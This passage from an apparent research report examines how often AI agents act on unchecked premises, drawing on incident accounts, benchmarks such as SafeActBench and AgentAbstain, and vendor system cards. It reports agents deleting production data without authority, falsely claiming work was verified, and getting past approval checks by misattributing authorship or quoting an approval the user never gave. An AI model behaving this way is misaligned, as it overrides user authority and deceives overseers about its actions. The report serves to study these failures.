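The log fits at least two explanations. The agent may have considered whether its action would affect production and wrongly concluded that it wouldn't, or it may never have considered production and so had no false belief about it. "I guessed" suggests the first, but a model asked to explain its mistake could easily write the same words in the second case.

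Models can give plausible but false explanations of how they reached an answer, even on simple tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one. This example is a single sum by an older model, which is very different from an agent's run.

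Some parts of an agent's confession can be checked. The PocketOS log should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume, and Crane found that the rules the agent cited were consistent with Cursor's published prompt and his own project's rules. Replit's agent also cited a real rule but was wrong about the rollback, so its candor about breaking the rule evidently didn't make its other statements reliable.

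Reasoning that the agent wrote before the action is better evidence because the outcome can't have influenced it, but it still may not show what the model relied on. A stronger test would be to return the model to the point just before the deletion and run it many times, changing only whether the volume is labelled as production. If the label stops the deletions, the agent's belief about the volume probably mattered. If the model deletes the volume anyway, a mistaken belief about staging can't be the full explanation. Pakhomov and colleagues used a similar method when they froze agents in a simulated environment and varied the receipts.

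An agent's confession can help limit the damage even when it is poor evidence of what the agent believed. Sina reports that Claude admitted the deletion and named the missing files before Baude had noticed they were gone, so he knew what to look for in Dropbox.

### How much of the harm came from the false premise

Several failures contributed to the loss at PocketOS. Fixing any one of them might have prevented most of the harm, so their contributions can't be expressed as percentages that add up to 100. It is more useful to ask, for each failure, what would probably have happened if only that one had been fixed.

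| Only change | Probable result at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| **The agent looks up the volume** | It learns that the volume is in production and leaves it alone |
| **The agent asks before deleting anything** | Crane refuses |
| **The token works only in staging** | Railway rejects the command |
| **Deletion takes effect after 48 hours** | Crane cancels it |
| **A recent backup is stored separately, where Crane can reach it** | He restores recent data that day |

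Only the first change corrects the agent's mistaken belief. The second concerns the agent's authority, because nobody had asked it to delete any volume, even one that held only test data. The last three would have limited the harm even if the agent had held the same belief and made the same decision.

The agent sent the command partly because of the false premise. PocketOS's customers were still without their records a day later because the deletion was immediate and Crane couldn't see a recent backup. Railway eventually recovered everything, so the lasting harm was the disruption and the emergency work.

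Railway's staff already knew that deleting a volume through the API, the interface that programs use, was immediate and permanent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's help forum, an employee explained this to a customer who asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway extended it to API deletions after the PocketOS incident.

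In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that losses like these are failures of tools, not agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which sells database tools and would benefit if readers agreed. The PocketOS case partly supports the argument, since better tools would have stopped or reversed the deletion. But permissions can't prevent every mistake. An agent that needs to edit a folder of lecture notes may have permission to overwrite or delete any file in it, and it must understand the task correctly to know which ones to leave alone.

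In the other incidents, too, the final loss depended heavily on where the copies were, so its size is a poor measure of how careless the agent was. Baude lost a year of notes but recovered them all because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. The developer with 48,000 missing files had version history, but the same deletion damaged the local copy. Replit's agent was working directly on the production database, and a rollback limited the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones.

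### What incident collections can show

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, lists PocketOS as incident 1469, based on three reports. Entries like this show that a kind of failure can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often, because nobody reports sessions in which an agent finished its work without trouble.

The number of published incidents depends on how many sessions there were, how often one went wrong, and how often someone noticed and reported it. Suppose ten mistaken deletions become public in a year. If there were 10 million sessions and one deletion in a hundred became public, there were 1,000 deletions, or one in 10,000 sessions. If there were a billion sessions and one deletion in ten became public, there were 100 deletions, or one in 10 million sessions. Because the same ten reports fit rates that differ by a factor of a thousand, estimating the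 rate requires a sample of ordinary sessions.

Reports also skew towards harms that people notice. Developers often post about a lost database, but a customer who receives an undeserved refund may say nothing, and the shop may never find out. Incident databases leave out cases where an agent acted on an unchecked belief that happened to be true, such as the lucky successes that Rabinovich and colleagues found in airline tests. Claude appears in most of the incidents described here, but without usage figures for each product, this could reflect its popularity with developers or press attention.

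Counting articles would exaggerate the number of incidents. At least six articles in three languages covered an AI coding agent's deletion of 48,000 files. TechRadar ran two of them, *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), and SC Media UK ran *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. They all appear to be based on one developer's account, so they don't independently confirm it.

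A count of "hallucination incidents" can mislead because it groups cases where an agent acted by itself with cases where a person acted on a model's output. In the AI Incident Database's *Claude Console Reportedly Generated Phantom Legal Quotations in Trump Layoffs Court Filing*, a lawyer used Claude to draft a motion and filed a version with quotations that Claude had invented.

Lists compiled by companies or victims are best treated as leads. Madden mentions an agent that dropped 87 database tables after a warning and another that deleted a hosted database along with its snapshots. Crane lists a lost dissertation and a $57,000 incident involving a website's content system. Determining whether a false premise was involved in such cases requires a dated account of the task and the commands, and ideally the log. The cases may also overlap with known incidents. For example, Madden's case of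 a database wiped during a code freeze closely matches the Replit case.

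## How often agents act before checking in tests

Researchers can calculate how often agents act before checking from tests but not from published incidents, because they know how many test cases they ran and which facts each one required. An early test, ToolEmu (2024), used an emulated sandbox to expose the risks of high-stakes tool calls, according to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026). Many later tests scored only whether agents completed their tasks. SafeActBench, which Lin and colleagues introduced in *From Evidence to Action*, also scores whether the agent had the facts it needed before it acted.

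### When an action counts as supported

For an action *a*, Lin and colleagues write *R*(*a*) for the set of facts that the agent must establish first. The rule is then:

Supported(*a*) ⟺ every *r* in *R*(*a*) is established before *a*

For the refund of charge C2, *R*(*a*) contains the four facts about C2's identity, duplication, eligibility and amount. If the agent lacks any of them, the refund is unsupported, whatever else it knows. An agent that refunds C2 and then opens C2's record has also broken the rule, because it got the evidence too late.

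A fact counts as established if the task description or an earlier tool result shows it for the right object in its current state. A fact about one object therefore doesn't count for another, and neither does an out-of-date record of the right object. The same rule applies to the results of the agent's own actions, so an email that quotes a refund number must use the number returned by that refund. The scoring program keeps an "Evidence Ledger" of what the agent has seen, the call that returned it, and the object it describes.

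The program compares the ledger with a list of requirements that the agent can't see. It doesn't evaluate the model's reasoning, and no language model acts as judge. Agents can establish the same fact in different ways, such as by using another tool or combining two records.

### The five kinds of case

SafeActBench has 656 invented cases in six fields: customer service, engineering, legal and financial work, research assistance, smart homes, and healthcare. The cases fall into five groups, called protocols.

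| Protocol | Cases | The agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| **Legacy** | 86 | Judge a described action: allow, block or defer |
| **V0** | 175 | Investigate, then stop without acting |
| **V1** | 131 | Investigate, then take one action |
| **V2** | 132 | Take several actions in a fixed order, using earlier results in later steps |
| **V3** | 132 | Take several actions, some of which must wait for others |

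In V0 to V3, the agent has to find the evidence itself. A case typically requires about six lookups, and one requires 17. The agent passes only if it gets everything right, including the investigation.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in the Inspect harness and in one associated with the model's family, such as Claude Code for Claude. Each of the ten model-harness combinations attempted every case three times.

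### What the agents did

Across all cases, the agents' pass rates ranged from 37.7% (GLM-5.2 in ZCode) to 67.2% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code). The single-action cases show most clearly when agents act. The table shows the results for each model in its family's harness.

| Model | Described actions judged correctly | Single-action cases passed | Attempts made before the evidence was complete | Passed, if evidence was complete before the attempt |
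|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 100% |
| **Qwen3.8-Flash** | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| **GLM-5.2** | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% | 97.7% |

Across the ten combinations, agents made at least one premature attempt in 37.0 to 66.9% of the episodes in which they tried to act. When the evidence was complete, they passed 93.2 to 100% of the time in nine combinations and 83.3% of the time in the tenth, DeepSeek in Inspect. Acting early accounted for nearly all of Claude Opus 5's failures in single-action cases in Claude Code.

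In every single-action case the full evidence supports acting, so the high pass rates after a full investigation don't show that agents heed unfavourable evidence. An agent that has gathered the full evidence only needs to choose the right tool, object and details, though it can still get these wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, read that a bibliography's identifier was "cites_filtered_v3" but submitted "cset_filtered_61". The agents may also have completed their investigations more often in easier cases. If so, making them finish every investigation would not raise the pass rate to nearly 100%.

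Many of the early actions may have been correct by luck, because each single-action case has a right action that an agent can take without completing the checks. The rate of early action therefore measures how often agents acted on unverified beliefs, including those that were true.

Failures were different in the V0 cases, in which the agent shouldn't act at all. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code failed 36.6% of these cases. It stopped before finishing the investigation in 34.9% of them, so it could have taken a wrong action in at most 1.7%. In one failed case, Claude investigated a request to backdate a refund, found no proof of cancellation, and refunded nothing. It failed because it reported "block" when the right answer was "defer".

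An agent can also reduce its early actions by acting less. GLM-5.2 acted early in 66% of single-action cases in ZCode and 29% in Inspect. But it never acted in 1% of cases in ZCode and 37% in Inspect, so its overall failure rate was nearly the same in both.

Cases with several actions give the agent more chances to miss something. The agent lacked a required fact for at least one action in 12 to 80% of V2 episodes and 24 to 61% of V3 episodes, depending on the combination. GLM-5.2 in ZCode had the highest rate in both groups.

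### Judging an action and investigating one

All five models judged described actions well but did much worse when they had to investigate and act. The two groups contain different cases, so the second might be harder. Lin and colleagues therefore gave three combinations the same 100 single-action cases in two forms. In the static form, the agent received all the evidence and a proposed action, and judged whether to allow it. In the interactive form, the agent did the original task.

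DeepSeek in Inspect judged 95% of the actions correctly but passed only 52% of the interactive cases. For GLM-5.2, the same two scores were 97% and 28% in Inspect, and 99% and 33% in ZCode. All three combinations also rejected all 24 proposals that contained a wrong detail, so the models weren't just approving everything.

The interactive form differs in two ways, because the agent has to find the evidence and also work out the action. Another experiment supplied the proposed action in both forms. It used 33 tasks in three versions, one with a valid proposal, one with a wrong detail and one with a decisive record missing. The agent answered allow, block or defer in both forms, but in the interactive form it had to look up the evidence itself.

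The gap was now much smaller. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was correct 100% of the time when given the evidence and 94.9% when it had to investigate, while GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 99.0% and 93.9%. GLM-5.2 in Inspect did better when it investigated, though it also gave 23 unusable answers when given the evidence and only one when investigating.

So strong agents can usually find the relevant records when someone names an action and asks whether it is allowed. However, this experiment scored only the final answer, which an agent could get right without opening every required record, so some of the improvement may come from the more lenient scoring. Earlier agents also showed a gap between judging and acting. Tang et al. (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that these agents often carried out risky actions even though their underlying models could recognise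 the risk.

### What agents do when a record is missing

Acting early does little harm if the agent would have stopped on finding a problem. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing the evidence in 43 single-action cases while leaving the task and tools unchanged. They tested DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, each in its own family's harness, but not Claude or GPT.

The researchers first made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent could no longer establish that the action was right. They then kept the record unavailable and varied what else the agent was told. The table shows how many episodes contained an action. An effect counts as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

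| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Record available** | 41 of 42 | 36 of 43 | 42 of 43 | (starting point) |
| **Record withheld** | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 | Yes, compared with available |
| **Withheld, evidence laid out** | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 | Only for Qwen |
| **Withheld, requester vouches for it** | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 | Yes, for all three |
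| **Withheld, task marked urgent** | 18 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 23 of 42 | No |
| **Withheld, explicit warning** | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 | No |

Withholding the record stopped many actions, but the agents still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of episodes. In 65 of the 66 episodes with an action, the agent called the tool that normally returns the missing record. This suggests that many agents looked for the record and acted without it, but the call may have been for a different record or may have come after the action.

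In 22 of the cases, the researchers also made a version in which the record existed but ruled out the action. For a refund, this would be like changing "eligible" to "not eligible". The share of episodes in which agents acted fell by 55 to 70 percentage points, so they often responded to the contradiction. This drop looks larger than the one for a missing record, but the two figures cover different cases. When DeepSeek ran in Inspect on 20 cases that had both versions, it acted in 5 of them whether the record was missing or ruled out the action.

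When the agents received the relevant tool responses together instead of having to find them, but still without the decisive record, all three acted less often. The reduction was clear only for Qwen. When irrelevant records were added to the package, the agents made about one extra lookup per episode, but how often they acted didn't clearly change.

The requester's message had the largest effect. When it claimed that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, agents were much less likely to act. By contrast, in the example from Rabinovich and colleagues, nearly every agent took a clinic customer's word for it when she mentioned her Gold membership. One possible explanation is that the message drew agents' attention to a particular record, which then turned out to be missing, whereas the clinic's agents never looked. Lin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

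Marking the task as urgent had no clear effect, nor did a system message warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe. With only 43 cases, the intervals are wide, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. An agent that returned an unusable answer also counted as not acting, so fewer actions don't always mean more correct refusals.

### Tests of knowing when to hold back

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task, while the other has a single change to the request, records or tools that makes acting wrong. For example, one task is to write a briefing from a file that should be the approved 2024 draft, but in the changed version the registry lists the approved version as 2025.

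An agent gets credit for a task only if it handles both versions correctly, the one where it should act and the one where it should hold back. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and choosing at random can't score more than 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks correctly when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back.

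The models did worst when sources conflicted, getting an average of 28% of those pairs right, and best when they lacked a necessary tool (67%). The consequences of a mistake made little difference to how often models refused. When they should have held back, they refused 63% of tasks that would change something and 62% of tasks that only called for a report.

In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop appeared only during the run, a tool result had already shown the agent that reason. An extra lookup wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the agent had the information and didn't act on it. This is compatible with the high pass rates after full investigation in SafeActBench, because the full evidence in its single-action cases always favoured acting. Agents' reports afterwards may not reveal the problem. In *HANDBOOK.md*, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently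 stating that it had followed the company's handbook.

In 2.6% of the runs that called for holding back, the agent took the action or delivered the report but said it had declined. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. Language models generated the tasks and judged the agents' replies, but three human reviewers each found 94 to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs well designed.

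According to Liu and colleagues, *Agentic Abstention*, by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), adapts existing tests of web shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks are impossible. For instance, a request might rest on a false premise, or a shopper might want an item that the shop doesn't have. The researchers measured whether agents stopped and how quickly. Delay matters because an agent that recognises the problem a few steps late may already have changed something.

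### Skipped checks behind correct results

Rabinovich and colleagues used a program to find skipped checks in airline runs that ended correctly. For each change an agent made to a booking, the program replays code generated from the airline's policy and notes which records that code has to read. It then searches the log for the same lookup or an equivalent one, and reports a near miss if it finds none.

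Agents most often skipped checking that a new flight was available before moving a passenger to it. Some also relied on the payment method in the original booking, which might no longer have been valid.

The near-miss rate among runs with correct results is higher than the reported 8 to 17%. Near misses all come from correct runs, but the reported rates divide them by every run in which the agent changed something, including runs that ended wrongly. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, had about 12 near misses, which is 8% of the 144 runs in which it made a change but at least 15% of its about 78 correct runs.

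The near-miss rates are well below SafeActBench's rates of early action. One reason is that a run counts as a near miss only if the agent skips a check and happens to get the right result. If the result is wrong, the run counts as an ordinary failure. Measured rates also differ by kind of work. *PolicyGuide* found no changes without a required lookup in successful telecom runs, compared with nearly half in retail, although the telecom measure was too crude to show that agents were more careful there.

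### Coding agents that fix what already works

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a bug report wrongly implies that the bug still exists. The researchers took 200 real bug reports, applied the correct fix to each program, and then gave the report to an agent. The agent should have left the program alone, though it could add tests or comments. Across five models, the agents made unnecessary edits in 35 to 65% of cases, even with a working test environment and a project history that showed the fix.

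Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked more often in runs where it correctly left the program alone than in runs where it made unnecessary edits. It tried to reproduce the bug before any edit in 49% of the correct runs, compared with 30% of the others, and looked at the project's history in 64%, compared with 31%. But in about a quarter of the runs with unnecessary edits, the agent had explicitly recognised that the bug was already fixed.

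Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first barely changed the result for Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 mini did worse. Both improved when also told to make no changes if the bug was gone. Sonnet 4.6 then left the program alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 88.5%, up from 60.5%.

The same instruction made the agents do worse when an earlier fix had failed to remove the bug. The share of these cases in which they made no change rose from 71% to 81% for one model and from 77% to 94% for the other. The agents acted too little because they wrongly assumed that the earlier fix had worked.

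Outdated instructions can also cause needless edits. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents projects with an outdated AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs. It removed a median of 198 lines in those 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this test, so one agent's rate can be a poor predictor of another's.

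### From test rates to real-world harm

None of these tests directly estimates how often agents cause harm. Their designers chose cases in which something needed checking, whereas in many real tasks the instructions already supply all the facts. SafeActBench also gave agents ten minutes and a limited number of lookups per case, so some may have investigated less than they would in a real job.

SafeActBench also sets a strict standard of evidence. An agent that opens five of six required records and then acts gets the same score as one that opens none. In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to submit a compliance report, archive the receipt, create a deadline task and close the filing. It made 21 lookups and completed the first three actions. The system rejected the fourth because Claude hadn't established one required legal rule, so it failed the whole case. A company might reasonably insist that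 an agent establish that rule first, but most people wouldn't call this agent careless.

Still, two human reviews support the scoring. Lin and colleagues had people review 300 actions from the agents' runs, using only what the agent had seen by the time it acted. In all but five cases, the reviewers agreed with the program on whether the action was supported. In a separate review of 120 cases, people worked out which facts were necessary before seeing the official list. They agreed with each other on 93% of judgments about whether a requirement was necessary, and a third person settled the rest.

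The actions also differ greatly in how much harm they could do. SafeActBench includes refunds and patient-care tasks, but also submitting a bibliography and disabling a faulty air sensor. All of these are consequential, but many are reversible. Developers can usually undo a coding agent's unnecessary edits if they notice them and have kept the earlier version.

Estimating harm from a rate of early action requires knowing how often the unchecked premise is false and what happens when it is. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 refund requests and acts early on 400. If 5% of those 400 claims are false and a full check would have exposed them all, the shop pays 20 refunds by mistake; if 0.5% are false, it pays two. SafeActBench is relevant only to the number of early actions, which would also change with the shop's own tasks, tools and rules.

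## How often it happens in everyday use

AI developers can sample ordinary work by reading their own employees' sessions with agents, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Several of the figures below cover behaviour closely related to consequential actions on unverified beliefs, but none measures those actions directly.

### Anthropic's sample of 886 uses

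Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes a sample of 886 day-to-day internal uses of a nearly final version, which the company searched for cases where the model fell short of a competent human researcher.

Anthropic had Claude read the transcripts and pick out clear problems that seemed fixable, as well as mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. It then grouped similar problems together and published an example from each of five clusters.

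| Problem | Uses | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated an unverified guess as fact** | 41 | 4.6% | Called a software release healthy after looking for only one type of error |
| **Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't** | 16 | 1.8% | Said it had verified a revenue report "end-to-end" without running it |
| **Worked around a block** | 9 | 1.0% | Tried to attribute its code to a human to avoid a second review |
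| **Ignored an instruction or required step** | 4 | 0.5% | Built a screenshot tool without checking its notes, which described a better one |
| **Invented key details** | 3 | 0.3% | Reported a security flaw on the basis of a test it never ran |

At these rates, an engineer who runs five sessions a day would see Claude state an unverified guess as fact about once a week. If the 886 uses were a random sample, the true rate for such guesses is probably between 3.4% and 6.2%, and the rate for invented details is probably between 0.1% and 1.0%.

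Anthropic also labelled each example with the kinds of failure it involved. One label, "reckless action", means taking a consequential or destructive action based on unverified or fabricated information in the model's context or memory files. That is very close to this report's subject, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 886 uses involved such an action. Two of the five examples have the label, but Anthropic chose all five partly for their severity, so they don't show how common such actions are.

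In one of the two, an employee wanted some code merged, but code written by an agent needed two approvals. Claude had written a note in its memory files to always list the human as the author. It followed the note so that the code would need only one approval, and a permission check blocked it. The main problem was that Claude acted without authority. In the other, Claude needed screenshots of a website and built a tool that could have taken control of the user's browser. It noticed that the user was in a video meeting, used the tool anyway, and then found a note describing the method the user preferred. That method worked the first time, so reading the notes earlier would have avoided the risk.

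### A release reported as healthy

In the example for the largest cluster, several unchecked claims built up in one session. An engineer had just launched a change to a production system and asked Claude to monitor it. After about six minutes, Claude reported no signs of errors. It had searched for one error name and found nothing. An hour later, it told the engineer it had seen no reason to switch the change off, but left the decision to them.

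Meanwhile, errors were accumulating under other names, including 77,000 of one type. Once the incident was clear, Claude estimated it had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests. The real number was around a million. Claude's estimate was too low because it left out requests that never finished normally. Claude then linked the incident to an alert that had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change. It had copied this link from another agent's report without comparing the times, and it found the mistake only when the engineer questioned it.

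Claude's errors in this account were all statements, and they mattered because an engineer was relying on them to decide whether to leave the change on. The 41 uses in this cluster may therefore include both guesses that led to a bad decision and guesses that had no effect, and Anthropic doesn't separate them.

The same is true of the false reports of finished work. Claude ran several checks on the revenue report's code but never ran the report itself, which failed as soon as the user tried it. In the security example, Claude opened a session to test whether credentials with the same name could be confused, but did nothing in it. It still wrote that one customer's requests could use another customer's credentials. That claim was a hallucinated belief, since the test never took place.

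In all three cases, a user's question or a failed run exposed the mistake. A false guess that nobody questions may look like an ordinary statement to the model that reviews the transcript, so the counts could be too low. They could also be too high, because Anthropic doesn't report having people check the labels. The users were Anthropic's own staff, who may set harder tasks than most customers and notice more errors.

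The rates are far below SafeActBench's 37 to 67% for early action, probably in large part because SafeActBench counts any missing fact. Anthropic looked for mistakes that would embarrass a competent employee, which might not include a skipped lookup that had no consequences.

Such lapses also occur in sessions that Anthropic considers largely successful. It published a few sessions of roughly median value to show what working with the model is typically like. In one, an engineer asked for a set of safety test prompts in six languages. Claude delivered them but overwrote a change that another Claude session had made to the same code. It also described the final code as verified by that night's run, although it had edited the code after that run, and the user had to push it to run the final version.

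### Destructive actions in coding sessions

Anthropic flags destructive behaviour in 1 to 2% of sessions, though it doesn't say how many sessions this range is based on. The cases it collected from internal use of Claude Code include deleting files, changing production databases and bypassing Git hooks, which are automatic checks on code changes. In each case, the agent lacked adequate authorization from the user or broke an explicit constraint.

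This category overlaps only partly with acting on unchecked beliefs. It includes cases where an agent reads a file, understands what it is and deletes it without permission, but may not include cases where an agent has permission to empty a folder and wrongly assumes that the folder holds only temporary files.

To compare models, Anthropic replayed these sessions by cutting each transcript just before the destructive action and letting a model continue for up to eight actions. In earlier trials, fewer than 2% of runs issued their first destructive command after the eighth action. When the model read a file that the original session had read, it received the real contents. Claude Opus 4.7 simulated the responses to all other tool calls, using a long description of the original environment. It then scored each run from 0 to 10 on several aspects of destructive behaviour.

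The judge saw only the tool calls, not the model's reasoning or comments, so a persuasive explanation couldn't influence the score. But the judge also had little evidence of what the model believed. The simulation adds another uncertainty, because if a model made a check that the original agent had skipped, Opus 4.7 may have invented the result.

Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have wider effects than those of either other model. For example, it might change a shared database instead of local code. It also bypassed safeguards and went beyond what the user had asked for more often than Opus 4.8 did.

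The replay scores don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because every replay starts at a point where some model previously acted destructively. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 sessions reach a risky point, and the agent acts destructively at 15% of those points. Then 15 sessions, or 1.5%, go wrong. If researchers replay those 15 sessions from the risky point, the same agent acts destructively in 15% of the replays, which is ten times the everyday rate.

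Some risky points are also more likely than others to lead a model to act destructively, and these are overrepresented among the sessions that went wrong. Anthropic found that models are more likely to act destructively when they continue their own transcripts than when they continue another model's, so it collected starting points from several Mythos and Opus models and averaged the results. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the scores still don't measure how often models act destructively in everyday use.

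### Missing information and shallow investigation

Anthropic also tested whether models invent things when a request depends on something they don't have. One set of 500 prompts asked the model to use a tool it didn't have, for instance to run code or query a database. Another 500 referred to something that wasn't there, such as an attachment the user forgot to include. In both sets, the correct response was to point out what was missing.

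| Model | Made up a tool's output | Made up a missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.7** | 11% | 8% |
| **Mythos Preview** | 15% | 6% |
| **Opus 4.8** | 5% | 9% |
| **Mythos 5** | 13% | 18% |

These aren't everyday rates either. Anthropic built the tool test from prompts on which an older model, Opus 4.6, had hallucinated, and users rarely request a missing tool without getting some kind of error message. The comparison still shows that a model can know more and also invent more when information is missing. Mythos 5 answered more factual questions correctly than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic attributes both results to the same tendency to attempt an answer instead of declining.

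Mythos 5 did much better on a test of lazy investigation. The questions, all about one program, looked easy but required tracing the code through several files, and Mythos 5 got only one wrong. It also noticed every planted flaw in a set of data-analysis tasks, though it was less likely than Opus 4.8 to fix them. In one task, existing code counted people with no recorded age as 0 years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the averages and explained the change, while Mythos 5 kept the zeros, mentioned that they distorted the result, and offered to remove them.

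Another test looks more directly at whether a model acts before checking. A user passed on a teammate's subtly wrong example of how to run an unfamiliar command-line tool. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, while Mythos 5 was more likely to run the command as given and correct itself afterwards. Correcting afterwards is fine if a wrong command only produces an error message, but not if it deletes something.

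Anthropic calls these diligence tests "toy" evaluations and warns that they are less predictive of behavior in long sessions, where such failures are most likely. This may explain why Mythos 5 answered nearly every question about code correctly but monitored a production release by looking for only one error name.

### How the rates have changed

Later models have improved unevenly. Mythos 5 was newer and more capable than Opus 4.8 but more destructive in the replay test. Opus 5 followed in July 2026, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reported "no new concerning alignment properties".

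Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, again a single model with two levels of safeguards, came out in September. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports fewer reckless actions in internal use than with some earlier models. Anthropic credits both better alignment and stronger controls on destructive tool calls, so the model itself may account for only part of the improvement. In the largest group of remaining problems of this kind, Claude destroyed its own work. The model also still often stated easily checked guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, and failed to verify important claims. Anthropic gives no counts this time, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 4.6%.

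In about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model, another model played the user and often the environment, and a judge scored what happened. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its inputs and falsely claimed to have finished tasks less than previous models did. But it was more willing than Opus 5, and about as willing as Mythos 5, to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. The scores are only useful for comparing models, because the scenarios are designed to provoke unusual behaviour.

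One of the scores, "reckless tool-use", is defined differently from the "reckless action" label from June. It covers consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and could be hard to reverse, whether or not the agent had checked its facts.

Anthropic also measured how often a model's final report on a training task contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, the rate fell from 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier flagged only clear-cut contradictions, so the true rates are probably higher. Other recent models scored between 0.16% and 0.30%, which suggests that most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.1.

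The lowest published figure comes from Anthropic's internal traffic, where monitoring found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model). This rate can't be compared directly with the 1 to 2% of sessions with destructive behaviour, because a session can include hundreds of completions. If each session had 200, one flagged completion in 10,000 would mean one affected session in 50, or 2%. The two figures also cover different behaviour, since an agent can get around a restriction without destroying anything, or destroy something that no restriction protected.

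A few of the monitored cases did involve invented premises. In one, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 got past the check by quoting an approval that the user never wrote. In another, it had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and reset the counter.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model still shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology exercises, such as citing research that is only superficially relevant. The finding fits the earlier pattern of overstated claims, but it concerns scientific advice rather than actions.

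### OpenAI's reports

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 classed unauthorized destructive actions as severity level 3 misaligned behaviour. According to nocode.tech, this level covers actions that users probably wouldn't expect and would strongly oppose, such as deleting their cloud files without permission. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, "though absolute rates remain low".

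Nocode.tech describes two examples from OpenAI's internal testing that resemble Anthropic's. In one, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, and it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7. The model may have mistaken these for the machines the user meant, and so acted on a false belief, or it may have simply decided to delete more machines, and so exceeded its authority. OpenAI's category covers both. In the other example, the model updated a research draft to say that an equation had been verified, though it had not checked it. Anthropic would presumably have placed this example in its cluster of 16.

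OpenAI reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. This category is also broad, and includes unauthorized transactions, data loss, excessive access and getting around controls. An improvement in any of these could lower the total even if the model didn't check its premises more often.

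The companies' categories differ too much for their figures to show whose agents are more careful. The results also depend on the harness. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes default settings that restrict file edits to the user's current workspace, though users can loosen them. Vaughan writes that all the reported deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol happened in full-access mode, which has no such restriction. An agent with a false belief about a folder outside the workspace would delete it in full-access mode but get an error message under the default settings.

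## Why agents go ahead without checking

Researchers have four main explanations for why agents act on premises they haven't checked. Developers' tests may reward guessing. The agent may have the relevant information without using it, or it may be so sure of the premise that a check seems unnecessary. In a team, each agent may leave the checking to the others. More than one explanation can apply to the same agent.

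### Scores that reward guessing

Suppose a customer asks the online shop's agent to refund "the wrong charge", and three charges on her account could fit. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance she means one of them in particular. A test awards one point if the agent refunds the right charge and nothing otherwise, and it ends the run if the agent asks a question. Guessing then earns 0.6 points on average and asking earns nothing, so the agent does better by guessing, and would even if it were only 10% sure.

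The result changes if a wrong refund costs *L* points. When the guess is right with probability *p*, it earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

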